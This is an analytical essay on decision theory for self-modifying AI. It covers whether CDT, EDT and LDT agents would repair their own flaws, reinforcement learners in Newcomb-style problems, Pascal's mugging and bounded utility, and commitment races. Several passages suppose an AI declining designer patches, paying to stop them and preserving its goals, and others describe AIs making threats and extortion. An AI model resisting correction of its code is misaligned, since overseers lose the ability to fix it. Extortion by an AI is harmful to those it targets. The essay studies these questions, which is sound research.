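Suppose an EDT agent hears of the scheme before any letter has arrived. Deciding then to refuse such letters gives it no evidence about the scandal, which has a 0.4 per cent chance of being real either way. It expects to lose $0.6 million if it becomes an agent that refuses and $100.2 million if it remains one that pays, so it would pay up to $99.6 million for a patch that makes it refuse. Once the letter has arrived, though, accepting the patch would mean refusing, and refusing would mean that there is a scandal, so the agent declines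 the patch for the same reason that it pays.

Some defenders of EDT, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, reply that an agent with enough self-knowledge will usually not treat its own acts as evidence in this way. Soares and Fallenstein designed the letter so that this defence would fail. The link between paying and the scandal comes from the researcher's rule for sending the letter, so it doesn't help the agent to know its own motives.

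An EDT agent would accept the patch in Retro Blackmail if it had not yet seen the virus, because its own acceptance is strong evidence that a copy running the same code accepts too. A CDT agent refuses that patch, though it never needed a repair for the scandal letter. CDT agents overlook flaws that involve things they can no longer influence, while EDT agents overlook flaws that involve things they have already learned.

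EDT could also hinder a repair by making it look like bad news. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Conditional on taking the best action, it has been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. Similarly, an EDT agent that was almost sure it would never rewrite its decision procedure might see a decision to do so as a sign that it had malfunctioned.

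### More than one place to stop

Yudkowsky has said there are "multiple fixpoints in decision theory". A fixed point of a process is something that the process leaves unchanged. If you keep pressing the square-root key on a calculator, any positive number gets closer to 1, while 0 stays at 0. Both are fixed points, and which one you reach depends on where you start. In self-improvement, the process takes a decision procedure and returns the one that an AI using it would install in its successor. The fixed points of this process are the reflectively stable procedures.

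CDT is not a fixed point, but Son-of-CDT is, because it keeps evaluating everything from the date of the rewrite. An EDT agent that rewrites itself likewise fixes the evidence it had at that moment as the basis for all later choices. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent both gain the ability to rewrite themselves at 7 a.m. The successors they install agree about predictions that nobody has made yet, but they disagree about earlier events:

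| | Successor of the CDT agent | Successor of the EDT agent | LDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor scans at 8 a.m. | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor scanned at 6 a.m. | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Scandal letter that arrived at 6.30 a.m. | refuses | pays | refuses |

The decision theory a CDT agent settles on also depends on when it gains the ability to modify itself. If one agent gains it at 7 a.m. and another at 9 a.m., only the first will install a successor that takes one box from a predictor who scans at 8 a.m. Supporters of LDT expect agents that use it to choose to keep it as well, though a full proof would need the account of logical suppositions that Soares and Fallenstein said was missing.

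A *suboptimal attractor* is a flawed procedure that self-improvement leads into but not out of. If LDT's supporters are right about Retro Blackmail, Son-of-CDT is one. Yudkowsky compared the situation with utility functions. An AI that gets better at applying CDT may not become an LDT agent, just as an AI that gets better at making paperclips does not start to care about people.

### Whether the successor would be exploited

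A 2018 Facebook discussion addressed how much this matters in practice. Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else, was more than 99 per cent confident that an aligned superintelligence using CDT would be good enough to secure humanity's future. He understood that it would soon stop being a CDT agent, and was willing to trust whatever it became. Yudkowsky thought that CDT might be adequate for a tightly restricted first system but not for an ambitious one, because LDT agents could take nearly all the gains from any trade with a CDT agent.

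Yudkowsky's example was the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer is a CDT agent and the responder is an LDT agent that predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent treats the refusal as a fact about the world and offers $9.99, since keeping one cent is better than nothing. The LDT agent chose its policy because it predicted that the CDT agent would respond this way.

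Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could think all this through in advance and replace itself with something unexploitable before any such rival existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent expects the rival to ignore the replacement and keep refusing. It therefore sees no benefit in building a successor that holds out for a fair share, and its successors will make the same poor bargains.

This depends on what the rival responds to. If the rival will inspect the successor's program before choosing a policy, the program is one of the causes of the policy, and the CDT agent has a good reason to build a successor that never offers more than half. Yudkowsky's argument works only if, as in Retro Blackmail, the rival has simulated the original agent's decision about what to build and sticks to its policy whatever the successor is like.

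The CDT agent would also have to be very sure that it faced such a rival. Let x be the probability that the rival would accept half from a tough successor, one that never offers more. A tough successor earns $5 × x on average, and a submissive one earns one cent, so the CDT agent will prefer the tough successor if x is more than 1 in 500. A rival that demanded only $9 would do better, because a submissive successor would keep $1 and the tough one would be worth building only if x were more than 1 in 5. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore seems plausible for a rival with an almost unshakeable reputation or more moderate demands, but it doesn't hold for LDT agents in general.

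Cohen also objected that nobody had said which agents count as the CDT agent's descendants. They can't be all the agents created after the first CDT agent, since some human has presumably already followed CDT, and every future AI would then be a descendant. He asked whether LDT agents would offer one cent to another LDT agent if its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen replied that what a CDT agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. If an adversary would treat some kind of new agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind.

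Neither of them quite settles it. Cohen is right that ancestry is a poor criterion, and a CDT agent would exploit any exemption it could bring about. But a rival doesn't need a theory of ancestry. It could check whether somebody built the agent it faces because they expected the rival to hold out. A submissive successor fits that description, unlike an agent built by an unrelated LDT agent. Applying the test would require detailed knowledge of the successor's history, though.

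In the same discussion, Linda Linsefors suggested that the successor could conceal its origin, either by making the rival believe that it had always been like an LDT agent or by leaving the rival unsure. A CDT agent would see the value of this, because the rival's beliefs are an effect of what the successor does. The successor might not have to conceal much. Suppose the rival thinks the other player will submit with probability z and will otherwise insist on an even split. Holding out for $9.99 earns the rival $9.99 × z on average, while an even split earns it $5, so it will hold out only if z is more than about one half. However, concealment doesn't help against someone who already has the original code, which is the case where the CDT agent most needs protection.

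Cohen also argued that the danger might never arise. An AI that got there first and had no limits on its power could stop anyone from building a rival able to challenge it. Even a limited AI would have to do this for Cohen to count the outcome as a success, so a better decision theory would add nothing. This is a strong reply to the ultimatum game if the AI does prevent rivals, but it does not cover anyone who acts before then, or agents too far away for the AI ever to reach. Son-of-CDT would still forgo any cooperation with those distant agents. The loss depends on whether they exist and what they could offer, which nobody knows.

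### Whether decision theories converge

In the replies to Tyre's question about seed AIs, one participant thought decision theories were more like values than empirical beliefs, so sufficiently intelligent beings need not end up with the same one. As evidence, this person said that CDT and EDT agents would modify themselves into different things. A second participant thought such divergence extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence wouldn't reliably lead an agent to cooperate with copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. The reply was that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate, but only with copies whose behaviour their commitment could affect.

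The second participant then accepted that convergence would not be complete and compared decision theories with prior probabilities, the beliefs an agent has before it sees any evidence. Agents with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates, but an agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero will never come to believe it. Priors therefore converge only within certain classes, and decision theories might do the same. The participant guessed that all the minds anyone is likely to build would fall into one class, but was not confident and said the question had not been studied.

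The comparison with zero probabilities seems good, but it supports the first participant more than the second. People usually come to agree about a fact because one of them predicted something that didn't happen. CDT and LDT agents can agree on every prediction in Newcomb's problem, including that one-boxers will leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. A CDT agent that watches a thousand players sees what it expected, so such observations give it no reason to change its mind. More intelligence will only help it work out the same predictions faster.

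Agents could still converge if they can reflect on their decision theories in some way other than by applying them. The second participant suggested that values are not fixed starting points either, since most minds only partly understand their own values and have to work out the rest by reasoning. If that reasoning depends on their ideas about decision and evidence, agents that begin with different values may also converge. Whether an AI would reason like this about its decision theory depends on how its builders made it.

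### Suboptimal by whose standard

So far, "flaw" has meant something that leaves an agent with less money than it could have had. Many philosophers would not judge a decision theory this way. Wolfgang Schwarz, who also defends CDT's step-by-step approach to planning, gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. You are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, but functional decision theory tells you to refuse, even though the demand has already arrived.

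Schwarz distinguishes two ways of comparing theories. One is to put agents in the same situation and see who does best. There the CDT agent does better, losing $1 while the functional agent is ruined. The other is to compare how agents do over their whole lives, taking into account that some of them rarely meet a blackmailer. Schwarz grants that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average by that measure, but prefers to compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the problems came about. Schwarz admits having no proof that this test is better. By this test, the CDT agent in Retro Blackmail makes no mistake, because once the virus is out, the agent loses $100 million instead of $150 million.

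LDT agents might be the ones with the persistent flaw. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. If he follows CDT instead, he has no children and a better life. A critic could say that an AI that reasoned as functional decision theory recommends, and saw no reason to change, would be stuck in a suboptimal attractor too.

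Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a similar complaint about both sides, with examples that include a defender of CDT and two of its critics. Writers often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and such claims "risk being little more than subjective opinions". Sjölander proposes measuring a theory by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow it, and shows that under certain assumptions a new theory, *personal decision theory*, does best by that measure. This formal definition makes the comparison precise, but people who disagree about Newcomb's problem can also disagree about whether it measures the right thing.

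The dispute matters less to someone building an AI than it might seem. Soares and Fallenstein point out that under CDT, an agent should pay in the ordinary blackmail case with the virus, but a builder should construct agents that refuse. The same is true of Retro Blackmail if the builder acts before the original code exists. So a builder who accepts CDT completely would still want the AI to refuse, and would have to program this in before launch, because the AI would decline to add it later.

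Schwarz also describes a way to get this result without changing the decision theory. Someone with strong pride might prefer ruin to giving in, and CDT would then recommend refusing. In Retro Blackmail, an AI that counted giving in as worse than losing an extra $50 million would refuse to pay, and the researcher would see this in the original code. Similarly, a CDT agent that cared about its copy's payoff as much as its own would cooperate with that copy. Schwarz would build this kind of AI for a world like ours, and accepts that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, the builders would have to add the pride before launch and accept its effects in every other situation, including those where giving in is sensible.

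### What reinforcement learners converge to

The agents discussed so far compared decision procedures and picked one, but many real AI systems learn how to decide through training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) worked out where this leads when the rewards depend on the program's policy as well as on its actions. In their example, other drivers who know that a type of self-driving car drives carefully may cut in front of it more often, so the car's careful policy affects its journeys even when it happens to drive aggressively.

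They studied *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing and the visible one is worth 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not its next choice. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The average rewards are:

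- for taking one box: 10p
- for taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- for the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes pays 5 more in the learner's records. A learner that takes one box nine times in ten earns 9.5 on average, but it finds that two-boxing pays 14 and one-boxing pays 9, so it shifts towards two-boxing. The opaque box is then full less often and the learner earns less overall, but two-boxing still pays 5 more. If the learner settles on a policy, it will take both boxes every time and earn 5.

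Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy. A value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every action. A learner that stops experimenting early may never collect the evidence that would lead it to take both boxes, so it can get stuck on one-boxing and receive the higher reward.

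Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in and goes there, and the best policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. A common type of learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it can't maintain an even split and keeps changing its policy forever. Learners whose choices shift more gradually as their estimates change did better in simulations of a version where being caught in one of the cities is less bad. They reliably found the best policy, as long as the randomness in their choices decreased slowly enough.

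The decision theory a learner ends up with also depends on whether it assigns values to single actions or to whole policies. Bell and colleagues describe earlier work on learners that score whole policies. In the boxes example, such a learner would compare an income of 10 from always taking one box with an income of 5 from always taking both, and would learn to take one, as an EDT agent would. The rewards may also come from an overseer, which can be a person or a program. Oesterheld (2019) showed that if the overseer scores an agent by the expected utility of its actions, the agent's behaviour reflects its own decision theory in some situations and the overseer's in others.

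These results are for simple learners, and Bell and colleagues left open what happens with other methods, such as those that adjust a policy directly. Later researchers have designed learners that end up behaving differently. Those in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) learn to take one box and make choices that generally agree with EDT, although the theory only guarantees sensible behaviour in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes idealized learners that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. This lets them reason about others that run similar algorithms and cooperate in ways that are impossible for learners that treat themselves as separate from their environment.

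*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent that keeps a set of possible models of its environment and chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Its designers had specified in advance that its rewards depended on its policy, so it did not have to discover this from experience.

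## Why an expected-utility maximizer would not repair Pascal's mugging

The flaws in CDT and EDT came from how an agent works out what would happen if it acted otherwise, but Pascal's mugging comes from maximizing expected utility, which CDT, EDT and LDT all do. A large enough utility can outweigh any probability above zero, so the agent may act on a stranger's absurd promise. A CDT agent sometimes has a reason to rewrite itself before a predictor examines it, but it is harder to find a reason for an agent to stop maximizing expected utility.

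### The mugger's proposal

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

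The number is huge, but it takes only a few symbols to describe. This matters for an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and every extra bit in the program halves its probability. If the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits to write down, its probability is about 10^−301, which would normally be small enough to ignore. But 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by 10^−301 hardly makes it smaller.

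Several readers replied that the stranger might just as well kill the people after receiving the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky thinks something like this works against Pascal's original wager, where the stakes are infinite and for every god who rewards belief there could be another who punishes it. With finite stakes, though, the probabilities would have to cancel exactly. One reader noted that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. If refusing makes the deaths more likely by even 10^−400, that difference will dominate the agent's calculation.

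Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with an offer in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal at first has good reason to refuse, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected happy days to Pascal, more than the one day his wallet is worth, so he hands it over.

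Bostrom's Pascal has an *unbounded* utility function, meaning there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. He counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and everything in the mugger's offer is finite. A mugger could demand much more than a wallet from such an agent. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, an online essay reviewing the proposed solutions, gives the examples of spending its life searching the Bible for hidden messages or helping to bomb some buildings.

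### Expected utilities that do not converge

An agent with unbounded utility may be in trouble even if it never meets a mugger. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen. The probabilities may be tiny, but they can't shrink faster than every computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of each of its untested options is undefined. The proof has four steps:

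1. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B eventually overtakes any computable function, and does so again and again. If some computable function stayed ahead of B forever, one could use it to write a program whose output was larger than B allows, which is a contradiction.
2. Turn each of these record-setting programs into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed so far, and predicts that the option under consideration will lead to an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. Such an outcome always exists because utility is unbounded.
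3. The agent's probability for each hypothesis is above some computable lower bound. B grows too fast for that bound, so infinitely often the utility is larger than one divided by the probability.
4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a finite value.

A bounded utility function always has a finite expected utility, so computable utility functions have well-defined expected utilities in this setting if and only if they are bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that interact with their surroundings repeatedly and compare whole policies. If such an agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected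 utility is undefined, and the agent has no way to choose between policies.

De Blanc points out several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The 2009 version assumes the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which is like caring about one's impression of one's family instead of the family. The agent could also have an uncomputable utility function, or could entirely rule out some computable worlds. De Blanc suggests a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

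A real agent can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it would get a finite answer, but if it thought for longer it would keep finding new hypotheses that could overturn that answer. It might well notice that its ranking of options never settled down and see this as a sign that something was wrong, but it still wouldn't know what to do about it. To decide whether to install a bounded utility function, the agent would have to compare the expected utility of its future with and without the change, and those two sums are just as unstable.

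Even with bounded utility, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments, and shows that the utility function must also be continuous to guarantee a best policy. For example, suppose pressing a button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth nothing. All these utilities are between 0 and 1, but whatever day the agent picks, the next day would be better. An agent that kept waiting for a better day would never press the button.

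### Would the agent install a patch?

This example uses made-up numbers and only two outcomes, so that the expected utilities are well defined. An AI with unbounded utility expects to receive an offer that, if genuine, is worth 10^15 units of utility. It gives the offer a 10^−12 probability of being genuine and would lose 5 units by accepting. The expected gain from accepting is therefore 10^−12 × 10^15 − 5 = 995 units.

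The AI could install a patch that makes it treat any probability below 10^−10 as zero. It would then count only the cost of accepting the mugger's offer, and would refuse. But it has to evaluate the patch using its current way of deciding, under which refusing loses 995. It therefore rejects the patch, and would even pay up to 995 to stop someone else from installing it.

The AI already knows that it will almost certainly lose 5 and get nothing. If it expects a million independent offers like this, it knows that it will probably lose 5 million and that there is only about one chance in a million that any of them will pay out. It still values the million offers together at 995 million. If none of them pays out, the AI has seen what it expected to see and has little reason to revise its beliefs.

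The CDT agent turned itself into a one-boxer to prevent a later choice that it already rated as bad. In the mugging, the AI evaluates the offer the same way before and after it arrives, so it sees no later mistake to prevent. Being known as an easy target would not give it a reason to change either, since it values each further offer at 995 and would prefer to receive more of them.

The AI might still find an error in its probability estimate. If it worked out that the probability should have been 10^−16, the offer would be worth only 0.1 and it would refuse without any patch. This kind of self-improvement is useful but doesn't solve the problem. If the mugger promised 10^20 units instead, the offer would be worth 10,000, unless the larger promise also made the AI more doubtful.

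### Threats are different

Refusing threats can benefit an agent in a way that refusing offers can't, because people may not bother to threaten someone who never pays. Suppose a stranger demands 5 units and threatens to do 10^15 units of harm. The AI again assigns a probability of 10^−12 to the stranger having this power, and believes that paying would prevent the harm. If the AI is known to pay, the stranger makes the demand and the AI loses 5 units. If it is known to refuse, most strangers will leave it alone, but one who has the power will do the harm anyway with probability q, perhaps out of spite. The expected harm from refusing is then 10^−12 × 10^15 × q = 1000q units.

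The AI will therefore adopt a policy of refusal only if 1000q is less than 5, which means that q must be below 0.005. It has to be at least 99.5 per cent sure that refusal would deter a real threatener. The more harm the stranger threatens, the surer it has to be:

| Harm threatened | Average cost of refusing | The AI refuses only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1,000q | 0.005 |
| 10^18 | 1,000,000q | 0.000005 |
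| 10^21 | 1,000,000,000q | 0.000000005 |

One of Yudkowsky's readers argued for refusing such threats because someone who gives in will face many more of them once others find out. If a reputation for paying would attract 200 demands, nearly all from impostors, paying would cost 1,000 in total. The AI would then prefer to refuse the original threat of 10^15 units for any q below 1. But a threat of 10^18 units would lower that limit to 0.001. If utility is unbounded, the mugger can always name a harm large enough that the AI would rather pay than take the small risk that deterrence fails.

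As Retro Blackmail showed, a CDT agent will leave itself open to some threats that an LDT agent would refuse. But both would learn only to resist extortion and would still accept the mugger's offer of 10^15 units.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

The AI's designers could give it a bounded utility function. A simple version values a gain of g units at g / (1 + g/C), where C is the ceiling. Gains much smaller than C keep almost their full value. If C is 10^12, the mugger's 10^15 units count for just under 10^12. At a probability of 10^−12, their expected value is slightly less than 1, so the AI doesn't pay 5 for them.

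An AI that already has unbounded utility would not make this change itself. It would expect a bounded successor to care too little about very large outcomes and to lose 995 by refusing the offer. Agents generally have reason to preserve their goals, and adding the ceiling would change them. The designers would have to build the ceiling in before launch.

They would also have to choose how high to set the ceiling. An AI with a ceiling of 10^12 can still fall for a mugging if someone convinces it that a vast promise has a probability slightly above 5 × 10^−12. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the opposite danger, where an immortal agent reaches its limit after a million years and stops doing anything because every action has become equally worthless. A smooth ceiling like the one above avoids this, since more is always slightly better, but an agent near the top will refuse to risk much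 for further improvements.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that if the total value of the universe has a ceiling, the importance of what happens here depends on what has happened elsewhere. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could count as trivial because many good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. They are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, which the AI would need to resist threats of unlimited harm, because additional years of suffering do not seem to matter less when there have already been many.

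### Doubting claims of vast influence

Another fix lowers the probability of the mugger's claim and leaves the utility function alone. The economist Robin Hanson suggested, in response to Yudkowsky, that very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others. If one person's choice determines what happens to 20 quadrillion people, the chance of being that person is roughly one in 20 quadrillion. This *leverage penalty* grows as fast as the number of people at stake, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. In the example above, if the 10^15 units were benefits to 10^15 people, the penalty would cap the expected gain at about 1, and the AI would refuse to pay 5.

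The AI might adopt this fix by itself, because the penalty is a claim about what is likely to be true. If it accepts Hanson's argument, it will lower its probability and turn the mugger down. If not, it will regard the penalty as a deliberate error that would make it lose 995. The outcome depends on the prior probabilities its designers gave it and on how it weighs arguments about them.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky pointed out a problem with such extreme doubt. Suppose a shabbily dressed stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Someone who thinks the chance that the stranger is honest is less than one in a googolplex should apparently keep doubting the offer even after the stranger snaps their fingers and something gigantic appears in the sky. Evidence that is a trillion times likelier if the stranger is honest removes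 only 12 of the 10^100 zeros from those odds. An AI with this penalty would be safe from muggers, but if that many lives ever did depend on it, nothing could convince it of this.

The penalty also affects more ordinary beliefs. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* applies it to global warming. If humanity survives for many centuries, trillions of people may be affected by what people do now, so the penalty would make it extremely improbable that anyone today can do anything about the problem. The essay adds that Hanson's argument would no longer apply if the universe contained infinitely many people, because everyone could then be in a position to affect a vast number of others.

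*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Its author considers this the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. He or she concedes, however, that lower probabilities would still allow some long-shot gambles, and that new evidence could make a vast effect credible again. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computing power, but called this a hack. Such a penalty would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

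### Ignoring small probabilities

Beckstead and Thomas trace the patch that the AI rejected to a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post, looks for a principled threshold. It assumes that expected utility is a good guide because gains and losses average out over many decisions. Someone who accepted one offer per second for 60 years, each with a 10^−21 probability of winning, would make about 1.9 billion trades and almost certainly never win. The post therefore suggests ignoring a probability if one would expect the event to happen less than once in a lifetime of such deals.

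As the post admits, people who followed that threshold would not wear seat belts. A lower threshold would avoid this, but any number seems arbitrary. Readers also pointed out that the rule's result depends on how one groups the risks. If unhealthy food adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, someone who considers the diseases separately will ignore them all, while someone who considers them together will change their diet. The length of a lifetime is another difficulty for an AI. If it expected to make 10^13 deals like the mugger's, it could expect about ten of them to pay out, so under the rule it would accept.

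Other people can exploit an agent that treats small probabilities as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a person who does this for any probability of 1/20 or less. This person will play a game with a 20-sided die in which they win a penny on any roll from 1 to 19 and lose everything they own on a 20. If the threshold is smaller, the other player only needs a die with more sides.

Suppose the designers install the patch anyway, with its threshold of 10^−10. The AI will refuse a single offer, and will see no reason to remove the patch because of it. But suppose it expects 1,000 independent offers and compares whole policies. The chance that at least one is genuine is about 10^−9, which is above the threshold. Accepting them all is worth about 10^−9 × 10^15 = 1,000,000 and costs 5,000. If the AI applies its new rule to this choice of policy, it will decide to accept them all, and may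 remove the patch to make sure that it does. The designers would therefore have to specify both the threshold and how the rule applies to long-term plans and to the AI's decisions about its own code.

Under the simple version of the rule, an agent would ignore every outcome if outcomes were described so finely that each had a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call *tail discounting*. The agent sets aside the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. But Beckstead and Thomas think this still leads to an especially implausible kind of caution.

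### The view that nothing is broken

All of these fixes assume that paying the mugger is a mistake. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that it may not be. *Fanaticism* here means that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain good. Wilkinson accepts that this sounds absurd, but notes that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

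Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, which they call *recklessness*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years of life.

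Anyone who wants to avoid recklessness has two options. They can refuse one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*, because it means that no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Or they can accept every trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which makes their preferences intransitive. Beckstead and Thomas don't claim that recklessness is the right choice, and they argue that it has serious problems of its own. For example, any chance of an infinite prize would outweigh every finite good.

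Wilkinson describes an agent that rejects fanaticism, judging a small certain good to be at least as good as a tiny chance of an enormous one. The agent cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and is very uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is wide enough, adding the valley's unknown value to both options can give the gamble a higher chance of reaching any given total, so the agent has to prefer the gamble. But the agent also knows that if it studied the Indus Valley and learned the true value, it would stop preferring the gamble, whatever that value was.

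Agents with bounded utility can avoid this particular inconsistency, but Wilkinson also objects that their choices can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, even when nothing they do will affect it. Wilkinson later defended a version of this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections by the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

These arguments make it harder to call the AI irrational for paying, but they don't show that it can function. Wilkinson compares gambles that have definite values, while de Blanc's theorem concerns an agent that considers every computable possibility and whose sums are therefore undefined. Wilkinson also defends fanaticism about moral value, and allows that an individual making a few decisions about their own life may have a good reason to reject it. An AI's designers could agree with Wilkinson about ethics and still not want a machine that anyone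 can control by making a large enough promise.

### What the agent could recognize as a flaw

One way to test whether an agent will see something as a flaw is to ask whether the agent, given its present beliefs and preferences, expects to do better after changing it. By this test, paying people who would not have threatened an agent known to refuse can count as a flaw. So can a miscalculated probability, and so does the rule of ignoring small probabilities when many small chances add up. An agent that rejects fanaticism and can foresee changing its mind about the Indus Valley may also have a reason to revise its rule.

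Paying for a one-in-a-trillion chance at 10^15 units passes the expected-utility test, and it looks wrong only by some other standard. Yudkowsky was sure that he wouldn't pay, and inferred that his mind does not work by Solomonoff induction, but he could not state the standard he was using instead. An AI that did work that way would have no doubts about paying. As Yudkowsky put it, "An AI is its code", so it would not check that code against human common sense unless the code included such a check.

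Beckstead and Thomas argue that making the AI unsure whether its utility should be bounded won't solve the problem if the AI handles that uncertainty by maximizing expected utility again. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 per cent to a theory on which accepting the mugger's offer gains 995, and 99 per cent to a theory on which accepting loses 5. If the two theories measure value on the same scale, accepting is worth 0.01 × 995 − 0.99 × 5 = 5, so the AI accepts. If it gave the first theory only 0.1 per cent, it would turn down this offer but accept one with a gain ten times as large. As long as it gives the first theory any probability above zero, a mugger can succeed by promising enough.

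Designers who want the AI to refuse such offers therefore have to build this in from the start, and a bounded utility function is probably the safeguard most likely to last. An AI with a utility ceiling of 10^12 calculates that without it, its successor would pay 5 for something worth less than 1. It will keep the ceiling for the same reason that an unbounded AI would refuse to add one. It would also keep a ceiling that its designers had set at the wrong level.

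## Losses before the repair

The AI would eventually repair some flaws, though not a missing utility ceiling, and the harm from those it repairs depends on what it loses first. Many early losses are recoverable. For example, an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for a year before it learns better is poorer but can recover. It would be harder to recover from binding itself to a bad policy, starting a war or handing its resources to someone else. Wei Dai worries less that an AI will settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it will make a subtler mistake of this kind, such as putting itself in a poor bargaining position.

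### Committing before thinking

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that AIs could end up in the same position.

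The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other. Committing first here means committing before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier in time.

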